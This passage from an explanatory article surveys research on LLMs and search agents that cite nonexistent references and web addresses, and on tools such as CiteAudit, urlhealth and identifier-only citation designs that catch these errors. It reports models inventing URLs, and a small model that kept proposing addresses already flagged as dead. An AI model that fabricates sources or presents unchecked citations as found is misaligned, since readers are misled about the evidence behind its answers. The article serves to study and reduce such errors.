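CiteAudit's system performed much better. But if 2% of references were faulty, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference submissions, only about 27% of its flags would be correct. The system also stores the references it has verified and accepts a new one without searching if it is similar enough to one of them, so it might accept a copy with one wrong author.

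The main comparison is between complete systems, so it doesn't show whether the splitting or the lookup produced the advantage. Part of the advantage may also come from a fixed procedure that ensures the lookup happens. When Shi and colleagues tried commercial models through their web interfaces, the models didn't reliably search even when told to. In CiteAudit's system, software runs the search whenever the system's memory has no match.

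### Web addresses that never existed

Search-enabled systems can also invent the sources they claim to have found. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten such systems had cited in research reports. An address counted as invented if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy.

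By this measure, the share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for the deep research mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may differ. Rao and colleagues describe their figures as conservative, mainly because they left out sites that block automated visits. But a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented, so the true rates could also be lower.

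For four of OpenAI's models, the archive had no copy of any address that failed to load. If these models had been copying addresses from search results, some of the dead ones should have led to real pages that had since disappeared, as some did for Claude and for OpenAI's deep research system. Rao and colleagues suspect that the four models wrote addresses without basing them on the search results, but they had only 296 to 402 addresses from each model.

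In a second experiment, the researchers gave three models a program called urlhealth, which reports whether an address loads and whether the archive has a copy. The models answered 435 questions and could check and replace their sources any number of times. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

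The remaining error is probably somewhat larger than this. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because the site blocked it or required payment. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these unclassified addresses in an automated browser and found that 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to each model's error. A separate table of all the addresses the models proposed also lists 2.4% of GPT-5.1's as dead or probably invented.

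GPT-5.1 may have avoided dead addresses partly by citing less. It gave an average of 46.4 addresses per question in an earlier test without urlhealth and 11.1 with it. Claude's average fell from 28.3 to 18.4. Gemini's fell only from 10.7 to 9.7, so its improvement can't have come mainly from citing less. The comparison is rough because the earlier test used more questions and a different set-up.

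Lookup was essential to these results, because reasoning alone can't establish whether a page loads. But it wasn't always sufficient. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the program and then proposed the same flagged addresses again, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers still didn't work. Software could have deleted those addresses without using the model.

### Leaving the reference to software

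Rao and colleagues suggest allowing a system to cite only pages that it has actually visited. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a stricter design for academic search tools, in which the model never writes a reference at all:

1. A database gives every passage in its collection a unique identifier and retrieves the passages that best match the user's question.
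2. The model writes an answer from those passages and marks each source with its identifier only.
3. Software checks that every identifier belongs to a passage that the database retrieved.
4. Software replaces each identifier with the full reference from the database.

The third step catches any identifier the model invents. The model cannot invent a title, a co-author or a year, because these come from the database. Errors in the database still get through, such as the wrong year for a paper that first appeared as a preprint.

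This is decomposition too, but it doesn't rely on a model to judge anything. The model handles the language while software does the exact recall. Choosing one of a few retrieved passages is also much easier than producing a reference from memory. Tay argues mainly from the design and reports no experiment that isolates its effect, though he mentions a 2023 thesis that found that three early tools of this general type, Scopus AI, Elicit and SciSpace, did not fabricate references.

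The design needs a fixed collection of known documents. The open web has no such collection, and it contains false references that have already been published. Tay gives the example of a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. When he asked the free version of ChatGPT to find it, the model answered that the paper existed and linked to a journal's web page, but that page only cited the nonexistent paper. The paid version sometimes identified the reference as false, but its answer varied with the wording of the prompt.

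Google Scholar makes this problem worse by creating entries for some works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. It marks these entries with the word "citation", but a hurried reader may take one as proof that the work exists. Tay says that OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't appear to create such entries. A lookup is therefore reliable only if it finds a record of the paper itself, not just a reference to it in another paper.

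Some papers that cite Tay's example are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If those dates are right, a person probably made the original mistake.

### Real references that don't support the claim

CiteCheck, CiteTracer and CiteAudit test whether a reference is real and accurate, and urlhealth tests whether a page exists. None of them determines whether the source supports the sentence that cites it, and neither does identifier-only citation. In Tay's example, a retrieved passage states that Singapore's first public branch library was in Queenstown. A model could write that the library was somewhere else and attach that passage's identifier. The software would then add a correct reference to a source that contradicts the sentence.

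Failures of this kind seem to be more common than invented addresses. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of AI search engines by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, in which the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. They also give citation accuracies of 78% to 94% on a 2025 benchmark for deep research systems, but on another benchmark, from 2026, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. These figures can't be read as a trend because the tests use different definitions of support.

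Checking whether a source supports a statement means comparing the statement with the source's text. *MiniCheck* tested GPT-4 on this task and found almost no benefit from splitting claims. The check also requires access to the text. A database search is enough to expose an invented paper, but the record of a real one may contain only its title, authors and publication details, and many articles are behind a paywall.
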